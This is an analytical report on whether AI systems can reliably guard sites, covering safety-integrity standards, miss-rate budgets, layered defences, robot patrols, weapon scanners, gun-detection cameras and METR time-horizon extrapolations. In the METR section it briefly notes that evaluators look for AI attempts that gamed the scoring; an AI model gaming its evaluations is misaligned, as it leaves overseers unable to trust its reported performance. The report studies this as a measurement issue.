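An engineering standard sets the acceptable failure rate directly, without reference to how reliable people are. The most general one is IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electronic safety systems. It assigns each protective function one of four safety integrity levels, and each level allows a tenth of the failure rate of the level below. For protection that has to act no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown valve, the level depends on how often it fails when needed. For protection that acts more often or continuously, the level depends on the number of dangerous failures per hour.

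| Standard | Counted | Failure rate or success rate |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, seldom needed | Per demand | Level 1 fails between 1 time in 10 and 1 in 100; level 4 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 |
| IEC 61508, often or always needed | Per hour | Level 1 fails between once in 100,000 hours and once in a million; level 4 between once in 100 million and once in a billion |
| Catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems | Per flight hour | About once in a billion hours for each kind of failure |
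| Detection at a nuclear site | Per intrusion | Often 90% for a perimeter alarm |
| Interruption at a nuclear site | Per attack | Calculated for each site and route |

Aviation regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure from the accident record. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them. The regulators therefore set the limit for all system failures together at one in ten million per flight hour. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, so they allowed each a chance of one in a billion. Manufacturers rely mostly on analysis to show that they meet this limit, since a billion hours is more than 100,000 years of flying.

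An hourly failure rate makes sense for flight controls, which the pilot needs at every moment, but it can make a bad guard look reliable. Suppose a site is attacked once a century and its guard sleeps through the attack. That is one failure in 876,000 hours, which would fall within level 1 on the hourly scale of IEC 61508. Counted per demand, the guard fails every time. Anyone using the standard properly would choose its scale for seldom-needed protection, but a vendor who quotes failures per hour of operation is using the same measure that makes the sleeping guard look reliable.

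IEC 61508's numerical targets apply only to hardware that wears out or breaks at random. Software doesn't wear out, and a mistake in it will defeat the protection whenever the triggering situation comes up, so for software the standard mostly prescribes careful development methods. A level 3 certificate for an AI camera's electronics would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the AI can recognise a burglar.

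Nuclear sites estimate their chance of stopping an attack by multiplying a chain of probabilities. The site detects an intruder only if a sensor reacts, its signal arrives and the operator judges it correctly. If the sensor catches 95% of intruders and the operator recognises 80% of the real alarms, the site detects 76%, even if every signal gets through. The response force interrupts the attack if it arrives while the intruder is still at work, so only early detection counts towards the chance of interruption. The site then multiplies that chance by the chance that the force wins the confrontation. If every detection came early enough and the force won nine times in ten, the site would stop 68% of attacks.

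Slow alarm assessment can make most sensors useless. In the Oak Ridge training example, a 45-second assessment left only five seconds to spare even when the alarm sounded at the perimeter. Almost all the detectors on the inner doors would react too late, however good they were. An AI that assessed the alarm in one second would make some of them useful again, which could help more than a tenfold cut in errors at the fence.

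### How many misses can a post afford?

None of these standards specifies how reliable the guard at a particular door should be. The owner can estimate that from the stakes. Let *a* be the number of attacks a year, *L* the loss from a successful one, *m* the miss rate, *f* the number of false alarms a year and *c* the cost of each. If the owner can bear a total of *B* a year from both kinds of error, then:

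*a* × *m* × *L* + *f* × *c* ≤ *B*

and so the highest tolerable miss rate is:

*m* = (*B* − *f* × *c*) ÷ (*a* × *L*)

Here are invented but reasonable numbers for a warehouse and a store of nuclear material.

| | Warehouse | Nuclear store |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 2 a year | 1 in 100 years |
| Loss per successful attack | $50,000 | $100 billion |
| False alarms a year | 300 at $20 each | 10,000 at $40 each |
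| Yearly budget for both errors | $16,000 | $500,000 |
| Left over for misses | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Highest tolerable miss rate | 10% | 0.01% |
| Successful attacks at that rate | 1 in 5 years | 1 in a million years |

The warehouse needs a guard that stops 90% of intruders, and the nuclear store needs one that stops 99.99%. An AI that stopped 94% would be good enough for the warehouse but would let through 600 times too many at the nuclear store. The human defenders in the 2025 exercises also failed about 6% of the time, so on the face of it the same is true of them. That comparison is somewhat unfair to them, because the mock attackers were well prepared and had studied the site, and most real intruders would be easier to stop. Still, at the nuclear store, matching human guards looks like a much lower standard than stopping 99.99% of intruders, while at the warehouse the two standards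 could easily be close.

The same figures can be used to decide how sensitive a detector should be. If a more sensitive setting cut the warehouse's misses from 10% to 5%, it would save $5,000 a year, which would pay for at most 250 extra false alarms. At the nuclear store, going from one miss in 1,000 to one in 10,000 would save $900,000 a year, enough to pay for 22,500 extra false alarms. But the formula may tolerate too many false alarms, because it treats each one as a fixed expense, when its worst effect may be on how guards respond to the next real alarm. A senior security official thought that false alarms, together with makeshift substitutes for broken equipment, might have made the guards at Y-12 complacent.

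The attack frequency is the least certain input. If someone attacks the nuclear store once every ten years instead of once every 100, the guard needs another nine of reliability, and if attacks come once every 1,000 years, it needs one fewer. Nobody knows the frequency to within a factor of ten, and changing the guard may change it. The size of the loss is also partly a moral judgement, since most of the people a stolen bomb would kill have no say in the owner's budget. This is a good reason for regulators to assume, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does, that a capable attacker will come, and to test whether the defence would hold.

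### Layers, and what defeats them together

No single guard, human or artificial, has shown anything like one miss in 10,000 against determined intruders. Sites try to get there by making an attacker pass several defences in turn. Suppose that a fence alarm, a camera operator and a guard at the inner door each miss 10% of attackers. If their misses have nothing to do with one another, the chance of getting past all three is:

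0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Layered protection is attractive because three mediocre layers together let through only one attack in 1,000, and a fourth would meet the nuclear store's target. These figures hold only if the layers fail independently of one another.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's misses come from one shared cause, such as a power cut. Each layer still misses 10%, but 1% of all attacks now meet a site where every layer is down at once. The remaining 9% of misses at each layer are still independent, so the total is about:

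0.01 + 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09 ≈ 0.0107

About one attack in 100 gets through, roughly ten times as many as before, although each layer performs as well as before when tested alone. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and applications of IEC 61508 often assume that it accounts for between 1% and 10% of a layer's failures. Adding layers with the same shared cause barely helps, since a fourth would only reduce the rate of successful attacks from about one in 93 to one in 99. If a tenth of the misses were still shared, each of the three layers could miss only one attack in 1,000 for the overall rate to fall to one in 10,000.

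When people guard a site, several safeguards often fail for the same reason. Y-12 had fences, alarms, cameras and patrols, and the same pressure on money and staff weakened several of them. Managers had dropped an extra barrier from the design, which some officials blamed on the budget, and the guard contractor had cut patrols. Repairs were piling up because technicians were busy installing new equipment. Officials received a daily list of everything that was broken, but nobody worked out what the faults meant in combination. At the Louvre, underinvestment contributed to the dead camera, the shortage of screens and the unreinforced balcony. Roth's auditors also found airport "layers of security simply missing", so multiplying the failure rates of all the supposed layers would have counted some that didn't exist.

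Copies of one AI model have the same learned habits, so they will usually reach the same answer when given the same image and instructions. If the model mistakes a person under a tarpaulin for windblown rubbish, a second copy checking the first will probably agree. Two human guards looking at the same blurry figure differ in eyesight, experience and mood, so one may catch what the other overlooks. If three copies of a model each miss 10% of attacks and share nine tenths of their misses, about 9% of attacks get past all three, only slightly fewer than the 10% that would get past one.

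Copies in different roles are less likely to fail together, because one that reads a fence sensor and another that checks badges see different evidence. If a badly placed camera causes one copy to miss an intruder, the copy at the door may still catch them. But both may depend on the same cloud service, the same software update and the same supplier's assumptions about what an intruder looks like. Replacing one copy with another company's model helps only to the extent that the two make different mistakes, and models trained on similar data may miss the same things.

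Copies of one AI can also fail together across sites. Imagine 1,000 warehouses, each with one burglar and a guard who misses one burglar in 100. On average ten burglars get in, whether the guards are people or copies of one AI. The ten who get past people have little in common, but the ten who get past copies may all have used the same trick, and a burglar who learns it can go on to the other 990 warehouses. A faulty update could also blind every copy on the same night, whereas human guards have bad nights separately. However, a supplier who finds the fault can repair every copy at once, which no employer can do with 1,000 people.

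To judge a second layer, a buyer should therefore test it on the attacks that got past the first, rather than rely on its average miss rate. If it stops nine in ten of those, it cuts misses to a tenth, which adds a nine of reliability. A second copy of the same model might do just as well on attacks in general but stop almost none of the ones the first copy missed.

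## How well do AI systems guard things today?

AI guards sold today are usually one layer of a defence that still includes people. With patrol robots, those people may sit in a distant control room, so it is easy to credit the robot with their work.

### Patrol robots

Two robot dogs patrol the car park and shared areas of 445 Cleveland, an Atlanta apartment complex, after dark, according to *Už i pracovníky ostrahy nahrazují roboti. V Atlantě hlídkují robotičtí psi*, a Czech iDNES.cz article based on an August 2026 Reuters report. Remote operators steer the robots, watch their cameras and talk to people through a loudspeaker, while AI software flags activity that looks suspicious. The manager said the robots had replaced two or three guards on night and weekend shifts, who had been afraid to approach groups that gathered where they shouldn't. An operator can send a robot to such a group,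 tell them to leave, and call the police if they refuse.

The robots come from a local start-up, Undaunted, which had 134 of them at complexes around Atlanta by October, according to 95.5 WSB's *Robot dog helps lead police to arrest metro Atlanta murder suspect* (2026). "There is a person on the other side of every robot", its founder, Bryan Dinner, said in WSB-TV's *Robotic ‘dog’ patrols metro Atlanta, helping stop crime before it happens* (2026). He told WSB-TV on another occasion that residents like the service because humans, not AI, control it. At a second complex, staff check alerts from the fixed cameras before they send a robot out, FOX 5 Atlanta's *'It was pretty cool': Robotic dog chases intruder from Castleberry Hills apartments* reported. The Atlanta robots are good evidence that guards can work remotely, but they provide little evidence that a site can do without guards.

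Dinner says that break-ins to flats at 445 Cleveland stopped once the robots arrived, car thefts fell by 75% and break-ins to cars fell by 65%. These figures would prove little even if someone with nothing to sell had collected them. A complex with about 200 flats may have only a handful of car thefts a year, so a 75% fall could mean a drop from four to one. Managers also tend to buy security after an unusually bad spell, when crime would often have fallen anyway. To separate the robots' effect from luck, someone would have to track a similar complex without robots over the same months. If thefts fell there too, the robots probably made little difference, while a rise could mean that the thieves had moved there.

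Results from a single site can be misleading, as in Salem, Oregon. The city put three robots in a downtown parking garage to deter trespassers, and complaints about the garage are "drastically down" since the robots left, according to 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*. A police sergeant couldn't say whether traffic-calming devices or a lingering effect of the patrols had caused the drop.

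The article, published jointly with the non-profit outlet Proof News, counts at least 21 deployments of security robots since 2015, at least 13 of which have ended. That is a poor commercial record but only weak evidence about reliability. Salem said it ended its deployment for lack of money. Dublin, Ohio, complained that its robot had identified no crimes in a downtown park, but there may have been few to identify. San Antonio's airport had a better reason to reject its robot, which struggled to scan badges and find its way around during a one-month trial and didn't respond efficiently when a door alarm sounded. Knightscope, the firm with the most contracts and the most cancellations, has since bought a company that supplies human guards.

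Data centres are a newer market. *Robot dogs priced at $300,000 a piece* (Angelo, 2026) reported that robot dogs were guarding some of the largest in the United States. At a Utah data centre, they also look for overheating equipment and report anything odd to staff on site, according to *Data centers are turning to $200,000 robot dogs to guard the facilities* (Jacobs). Ghost Robotics makes robots that stream video from the perimeter to security staff, and one of its executives told Business Insider, "We're not there to replace the human guard". *Biggest robot security deal ever?* (Koetsier, 2026) reported that Securitas, a large security company, had signed a five-year, $17 million deal with the robot maker Asylon for robot dogs and drones. The deal shows demand for the robots but not how well they guard, since a buyer may want a cheaper patrol more than a better one.

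### Six months in a California yard

Far better evidence comes from a yard in San Bernardino where thieves had repeatedly damaged vehicles kept by Caltrans, California's transport department. *Evaluation of Mobile Robot Teams for Security of Caltrans Equipment Yards* (Delshad Sisi and Linke, 2025) covers six months of night and weekend patrols there by two Asylon robot dogs in 2024. Asylon's remote operators piloted the robots and decided how to respond to anything they saw, so the trial tested the machines and the people together.

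Judging by their average patrol and idle times, no robot was walking the yard for about a third of the recorded time from May to early September. Short gaps at changeovers were normal, but some gaps lasted for hours. Operators kept the robots indoors when it rained, so a burglar could wait for rain. Delshad Sisi and Linke concluded that weather and technical faults could not explain all the missed patrols, and that human error had contributed.

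Even these figures overstate how well the system performed, because they leave out breakdowns. During two power cuts, one robot was stranded outside its charging kennel and the other was stuck inside. Their batteries ran flat, and the yard had no robot patrols for 80 hours the first time and 56 hours the second. Asylon had recommended two robots so that they could keep patrols going by taking turns, but both depended on the same electricity supply, which makes this a simple example of the common-cause failure described earlier.

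On August 22, the researchers staged a break-in. A yard employee was supposed to play the intruder at 9 p.m., but the operators skipped the patrol due at that time, so he waited in the yard for more than 45 minutes. When a robot came, he stepped in front of it and started opening toolboxes on the backs of trucks. The operator followed him for ten minutes but didn't call the police. The operators had seen a badge at his waist, and he neither hid nor took anything, so they concluded he was an employee on site after hours.

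The staged intruder was an employee, so the operators failed the test by correctly concluding that he wasn't an intruder. Their instructions had told them to judge for themselves whether a suspicious person was an intruder. Afterwards the researchers replaced that judgement with a rule that anyone inside the yard after 8 p.m. counts as an intruder, and that the operator must call the police at once. Software that can detect a person and check the time could apply this rule, but it would also call the police on every employee who stayed late. The trial ended before the researchers could repeat the test, and a single staged intrusion isn't enough to estimate a failure rate.

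The operators couldn't speak to the man through the robot because this version had no two-way audio. An operator in Atlanta could have asked him who he was. A thief might have lied, but the operators could have checked his answer with the yard.

In six months, the patrols found 13 unsecured gates and ten cases of fence damage but only three suspicious people: the staged intruder, an employee who had come in early, and someone outside who stared at a robot and walked away. The robots were therefore useful for finding weaknesses in the yard's defences, but they were barely tested against real intruders. People can also evidently get used to a robot's reports, as they do to an alarm that keeps going off. By the 90-day review, Asylon had stopped contacting staff about gates that staff repeatedly left unlocked, although the procedure required a report every time.

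The yard had no thefts during the trial, after four confirmed cases of theft or vandalism in the five months before it. If those four cases had been equally likely to fall anywhere in the eleven months, the chance that all of them would come before the robots did is:

(5 ÷ 11)⁴ ≈ 0.04

A 4% chance is low enough to take the robots' deterrent effect seriously. But the calculation assumes that thefts are independent, and a thief who succeeds may well come back. There was also no comparison yard, and the numbers varied widely even before the robots arrived, with repairs after break-ins and vandalism rising from 9 in 2021 to 23 in 2022.

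The savings are equally uncertain. Caltrans paid about $142,000 for six months of robot patrols at 112 hours a week, or $284,000 a year. One human guard at the yard cost $110,000 a year. If that guard worked 40 hours a week, matching the robots' schedule would take 2.8 guards and cost $308,000. At such similar prices, the choice would depend on whether robots or guards patrolled more reliably, but the trial did not include a human guard for comparison. Asylon has since lowered its prices.

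At the end of the trial, Asylon expected to introduce automatic patrols and software that recognises people and vehicles. In March 2026, it announced that a partner's AI would watch its robots' video, send alerts and write up incidents, with Asylon's operations centre still overseeing the patrols. Automation could reduce missed patrols, because nobody would have to remember to start them. The trial can't show whether it would also have led to a better judgement about the man with the badge.

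### Weapon scanners

Evolv's walk-through scanners use AI to tell weapons from harmless metal objects, and a person searches anyone the scanner flags. New York City tried them at 20 subway stations for 30 days in summer 2024. Police reported 2,749 scans, 118 false alarms and 12 knives, according to City & State (2024).

The false-alarm rate was 4.3%, about four times the rate assumed for the example gate, and fewer than one alarm in ten turned up a knife. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reported that police wouldn't say whether the knives were illegal blades or permitted tools such as pocket knives, so some may have been harmless.

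The Legal Aid Society called the trial "objectively a failure". It did lead to many needless searches with little benefit, but finding no guns isn't evidence that the scanners missed any, because it's quite possible that nobody scanned had one. Scanning ordinary passengers is a good way to measure false alarms, but it can't measure misses unless someone already knows who is armed.

In October 2022, a school's Evolv scanner reportedly failed to detect a seven-inch knife that an attacker then used to stab a student, according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). School officials made the scanners more sensitive, and the false-alarm rate rose to 50%. If that means half of everyone screened, a school with 1,000 pupils would have to search 500 of them every morning, so the scanner would save little work compared with searching everyone.

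The FTC brought its case in 2024, alleging that Evolv had deceived customers by advertising that its scanners would detect all weapons while ignoring harmless items. Evolv had also promised to cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. It later warned that its more sensitive setting would still miss some knives, cause more false alarms and might require extra staff. The proposed settlement barred the company from misrepresenting what its scanners can do and let some schools cancel their contracts. No court ruled on the allegations, but Evolv's own warning shows that the promised savings depended on how many missed knives a school would accept.

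### Cameras that look for guns

Omnilert sells software that searches video from existing cameras for guns. When it finds a possible gun, it sends a picture and a short clip to a person, who decides whether the threat is real. Omnilert's chief executive told CNN that the software detects a visible gun in less than a second and that an emergency response usually starts within 20 seconds (Musa, *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*).

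In January 2025, a 17-year-old at Antioch High School, near Nashville, shot a classmate dead in the cafeteria and then killed himself. Omnilert's software did not detect his gun. The company told WPLN News that the software hadn't malfunctioned. The school district had put it on only about a quarter of the school's cameras, and the one in the cafeteria was pointing at another part of the room. The software later raised an alert from the same camera when police officers drew their guns.

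The company may be right that there was no failure if failures are counted per gun in view of a camera that runs the software, but the system failed on demand if they are counted per attack, which is what matters to the people in the cafeteria. A better AI model wouldn't have helped, because a person watching the same cameras would also have missed the gun. Better coverage might have helped, and the district has since put the software on more cameras and installed Evolv scanners in its middle and high schools.

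Even with more cameras, time would still be a problem. As far as Omnilert knows, the gun stayed hidden until the shooting began. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told CNN that attackers usually draw a weapon very shortly before using it, so even perfect detection would almost never give anyone time to step in. As the Nashville district pointed out, that may be too pessimistic about attackers who walk through a building with a gun in their hands. But if someone draws and fires at once, a response that starts after 20 seconds can only limit the number of victims.

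Baltimore County had the opposite problem nine months later. At 7:04 p.m. on October 20, 2025, Omnilert flagged Taki Allen, a student sitting outside Kenwood High School with a bag of crisps. By 7:06, trained safety staff and a police liaison had reviewed the alert and cancelled it, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025). But the principal had also received the alert, and at 7:17 reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local station. Officers arrived at 7:23 and drew their guns on Allen.

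The principal watched the video, tried to reach the safety staff and spoke to the police before noticing the cancellation. Maryland's inspector general for education found that anyone who zoomed in on the picture on a phone could easily overlook the cancellation message, The Banner reported. Fifteen people had received the alert, most of them only for information.

The human check worked, and quickly, but the reviewers could only cancel an alert in the system, not stop a colleague from acting on it. The alert also lost its context as it was passed along, so by the time the officers set out, they were responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* describes their doubts once they were there.

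Baltimore County's reviewers ordinarily do far more than approve the gun-detection software's alerts. The software has sent thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Without a human check, officers would have rushed to schools thousands of times for nothing. The figure doesn't show whether the reviewers ever dismissed an alert about a real gun.

### Computer networks

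In network defence, AI agents can sort alarms and act on them, for example by disconnecting a computer that seems to be infected. If the twelve analysts who correctly sorted 83% of real alarms are typical, human accuracy isn't especially high. An equivalent public figure is hard to find for agents that handle a company's live alarms on their own.

Finding a flaw in a network's software before an attacker does helps only if someone fixes it. The same was true of the unlocked gates in San Bernardino, which the robots kept finding but someone else had to lock. Faster detection adds little protection once the people who fix flaws have more reports than they can handle.

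### What the machines do well, and what reviewers add

Machines are better at watching than at the other three guarding tasks, mainly because they can cover so much. Baltimore County's software searches the video from about 9,500 cameras, far more than a school system could pay people to watch. In San Bernardino, staff who answered a survey mostly agreed that the robots were good at covering the fixed cameras' blind spots. We can't tell from these cases what share of threats the machines miss, because so few known threats came past them. But even a mediocre detector is better than leaving a camera feed unwatched, as happened at the Louvre.

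Machines also do well at one half of the accounting task, which is keeping a record. Police in DeKalb County, next to Atlanta, use security robots in murder investigations, and the robots led them to a suspect in one case, according to WSB-TV's *DeKalb County Police use security robots to assist in murder investigations* (2026). Explaining a decision is harder. After the alert at Kenwood, an Omnilert spokesperson said that lighting and other problems with the image had made the crisp packet look like a gun. The inspector general instead blamed the position and angle of the student's hand. An employer trying to prevent another false alarm would not know which explanation to act on.

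AI systems are much weaker at judgement. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, told Proof News that AI can do well in narrow circumstances but "miserably" outside its training data. She expects no change soon, though she may be underrating how fast the models are improving. A site's rules can also make the judgement easier, as Caltrans's 8 p.m. rule did. A store where nobody may enter at night would suit an AI guard much better than a school, where hundreds of people walk around all day carrying things.

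Patrol robots respond mostly by talking, filming and calling for human help. That can be enough, as in Atlanta, where two teenagers who had been looking into parked cars ran off when a robot told them to get back. It works less well on people who realise that the robot can't do much else. In Tempe, Arizona, an onlooker outwitted a robot that had ordered people off the premises, and the onlooker's video of it went viral. In Nottinghamshire, England, police are testing a robot dog that goes first into armed sieges, but officers still make every decision about force, according to the Observer piece.

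Human review helps most when nothing happens until the reviewer decides and the reviewer can get information the machine didn't have. The Atlanta operators meet both conditions because they check camera alerts before sending out a robot, which then lets them look closer and ask questions. Review is closer to mere approval when the reviewer sees only the machine's picture, as Kenwood's principal did, or hears about the alert second-hand as a report of a weapon. Reviewers can't catch a miss like the one at Antioch, because the system doesn't send them an alert to review.

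## What do trends in AI performance imply about 99 per cent reliability?

Today's deployments show what AI guards can do now, but not how fast they are improving. The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, which covers mostly software work. It measures how long a task can be, in terms of the time a skilled person would need, for an AI to complete it at a stated success rate. An AI with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

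Forecasters rely heavily on this trend, but a guard who stopped half of all intruders would not be good enough for a high-stakes post. METR doesn't publish figures for success rates of 99% and above, so anyone applying the trend to such posts has to estimate them from it.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and times them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of most tasks is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which is less affected by one very slow person than an ordinary average is. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses estimates. METR then gives the AI six separate attempts at each task, looks for attempts that gamed the scoring, and fits an S-shaped curve to the AI's success rate at each task length. The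 50% horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%.

The result measures how difficult a task AI systems can complete, not how long they can keep working. They usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon is no evidence that an AI could watch a gate for two hours.

An AI with a 50% success rate may be much more reliable on some tasks than on others. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A second attempt can fix a random mistake, but it doesn't help with tasks that the AI always gets wrong.

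*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's current figure is about 3.6 months, from the November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the earlier rate.

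The original report had already noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, with time horizons doubling every three to five months, but it had only six data points for this, according to *METR Time Horizons*. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 AI models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new estimates fell within the earlier margins of error. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. This left a gap for the November update, which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

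### Why METR publishes no 99% horizon

METR has long reported time horizons at 50% and 80% success. In May 2026, the AI critic Gary Marcus complained in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar and that there are no data at 95% or 99%. He was responding to people alarmed by the latest graph. METR agrees that the data are missing and has explained why.

An AI that succeeds half the time on long tasks will reach 99% only on very short ones. To measure 99% reliability, METR would need many more of these short tasks, which are hard to design and time. One of the 2025 paper's main authors later estimated, in a note for METR, that this would take about 300 highly varied tasks for each band of task length. The paper used about 170 tasks in total.

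The tasks would also have to be almost free of mistakes. If 2% of them were broken or wrongly scored, a perfect AI would score 98%, and every AI would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

METR nevertheless expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar pace to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have grown at nearly the same rate. In the 2025 paper, their doubling times were 212 and 213 days. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR describes each AI's whole curve with two numbers, so the 80% horizon is not fully independent of the 50% horizon. The same METR author points out that doing better on very hard tasks can tilt the curve and lower the 80% horizon.

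The 50% horizon can also rise without the 80% horizon. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 set a record with a 50% horizon of four hours and 49 minutes, about twice GPT-5's. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A few months later, Claude Mythos Preview reached an 80% horizon of four hours, according to Naam. The 80% horizon did catch up, but in the meantime the 50% horizon would have misled anyone who used it to judge reliability.

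### If the chance of failing stays constant

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed the simplest way to extrapolate from 50% to 99% reliability. His 2025 paper, *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, treats a task as a chain of steps in which failing any step means failing the task. This fits METR's observation that agents have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out single steps.

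Suppose that the AI is equally likely to fail in each minute's worth of human work. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far, the hazard rate, and here it is constant. The success rate then falls with task length in the way that a radioactive substance decays, and the 50% horizon is the half-life. If *H* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is:

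*S*(*t*) = 0.5^(*t* ÷ *H*)

To find the horizon at any other success rate *p*, set *S*(*t*) equal to *p* and take logarithms:

*t* = *H* × ln(*p*) ÷ ln(0.5)

The 99% horizon is about 1/69 of the 50% horizon, because ln(0.99) ÷ ln(0.5) is about 0.0145. An AI with a 99% chance of completing each of 69 equal stretches of work has about a 50% chance of completing them all, since 0.99^69 is about 0.5. An AI with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would therefore have a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten.

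Ord could test the formula only at 80% success, where it predicts a horizon 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI in the paper, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. That ratio of 0.25 is reasonably close to the prediction for such noisy data. The formula fit human performance less well. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard rate predicts about 6% success at 12 hours, but the actual rate was more than 20%.

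### If the chance of failing falls

Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data in January without assuming that the hazard rate is constant. He used the Weibull distribution, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts. It adds one number to Ord's formula, the shape *k*:

*S*(*t*) = 0.5^((*t* ÷ *H*)^*k*)

If *k* is 1, this is Ord's model. If *k* is above 1, the hazard rate rises over time, as in a car part that wears out. If *k* is below 1, failures cluster near the start, and an AI that has survived the first stretch becomes less likely to fail in the next. Hamilton found a *k* below 1 for every AI he tested. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading AIs, and 0.37 for people.

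The horizon at success rate *p* is now:

*t* = *H* × (ln(*p*) ÷ ln(0.5))^(1 ÷ *k*)

With *k* at 0.6, the 99% horizon shrinks from 1/69 to about 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon. For the AI with a 16-hour 50% horizon, that is 50 seconds instead of 14 minutes. A falling hazard rate shortens the 99% horizon because both curves pass through the same 50% point, so the curve with more early failures has a lower success rate on short tasks and a higher one on long tasks. The result depends heavily on *k*. At 0.9, the upper end of Hamilton's range, the ratio is about 1/110 and the 99% horizon is almost nine minutes.

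METR's own curve gives a third answer. It is a log-logistic curve, which means that the odds of success fall by the same factor every time the task gets twice as long:

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *b* × log₂(*H* ÷ *t*)

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives the average slope *b* as roughly 0.6. The log-odds of 99% success are about 4.6, so the task has to be 4.6/0.6, or about 7.7, halvings shorter than the 50% horizon. It would then be about 1/200 as long, or just under five minutes for the same AI.

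Ord changed his mind about the constant hazard rate when he saw Hamilton's results. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he wrote in February 2026 that the rate probably falls, because the estimated *k* was clearly below 1 for every AI. But he found that the data don't settle whether the Weibull or the log-logistic curve is right. In Hamilton's comparison, each fitted better for seven AI models. The two curves almost coincide in the middle, where most of the data are, and separate at the ends. Ord puts the Weibull's 99% horizon at a twentieth of the log-logistic one, an even wider gap than the typical values above imply. He slightly prefers the Weibull as the more plausible account of how agents fail, but calls the 99% horizon deeply uncertain. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart on very easy tasks would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 such tasks.

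The Weibull figure may be too pessimistic. Applied to METR's human testers, with a *k* of 0.37 and a 50% horizon of an hour and a half, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about 0.06 seconds. That would mean people can't do anything with 99% reliability. More likely, the curve is wrong for short tasks, perhaps because, as the METR author notes, the testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. The AI curve could be wrong for short tasks too, although an AI doesn't get bored or give up for the same reasons.

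A *k* below 1 also does not prove that an AI becomes steadier as it works. Ord pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern, even if the hazard rate were constant within each task. The AI would fail the hard tasks early, leaving mostly easy ones, so the average hazard rate would fall. GPT-5 always passed some tasks and always failed others, which suggests that this mixture explains at least part of the pattern. A post with only easy decisions would then be safer than the curve implies, and a post full of hard ones would be more dangerous.

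### From ratios to dates

If the shape of the curve stays the same while the horizons grow, the 99% horizon follows the path of the 50% horizon with a delay. The delay is the number of doublings needed to make up the ratio between them, times the doubling time. On Ord's original model at the current pace:

log₂(69) × 3.6 months ≈ 6.1 × 3.6 months ≈ 22 months

Hamilton's data give some support to the assumption that the shape stays the same. Newer AI models had lower hazard rates overall, but *k* showed no clear trend.

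| Success rate | Curve | Horizon when the 50% horizon is 16 hours | Doublings behind | Delay at 3.6 months each | Delay at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Constant hazard | 14 minutes | 6.1 | 22 months | 43 months |
| 99% | Log-logistic | 5 minutes | 7.7 | 28 months | 54 months |
| 99% | Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 50 seconds | 10.2 | 37 months | 71 months |
| 99.9% | Constant hazard | 83 seconds | 9.4 | 34 months | 66 months |
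| 99.9% | Log-logistic | 20 seconds | 11.5 | 41 months | 81 months |
| 99.9% | Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 1 second | 15.7 | 57 months | 110 months |
| 99.99% | Constant hazard | 8 seconds | 12.8 | 46 months | 89 months |
| 99.99% | Log-logistic | 1.4 seconds | 15.4 | 55 months | 107 months |
| 99.99% | Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 0.02 seconds | 21.3 | 77 months | 149 months |

The 50% horizon reached about 16 hours in May 2026, when METR published its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview. If the current pace continued from then, an AI would complete 16-hour software tasks 99% of the time by March 2028 on the constant-hazard model, September 2028 on the log-logistic and June 2029 on the Weibull. At the old pace, the dates range from December 2029 to April 2032. An AI would reach 99.99%, the reliability needed for the nuclear store in the earlier example, between March 2030 and October 2032 at the current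 pace and between 2033 and 2038 at the old one.

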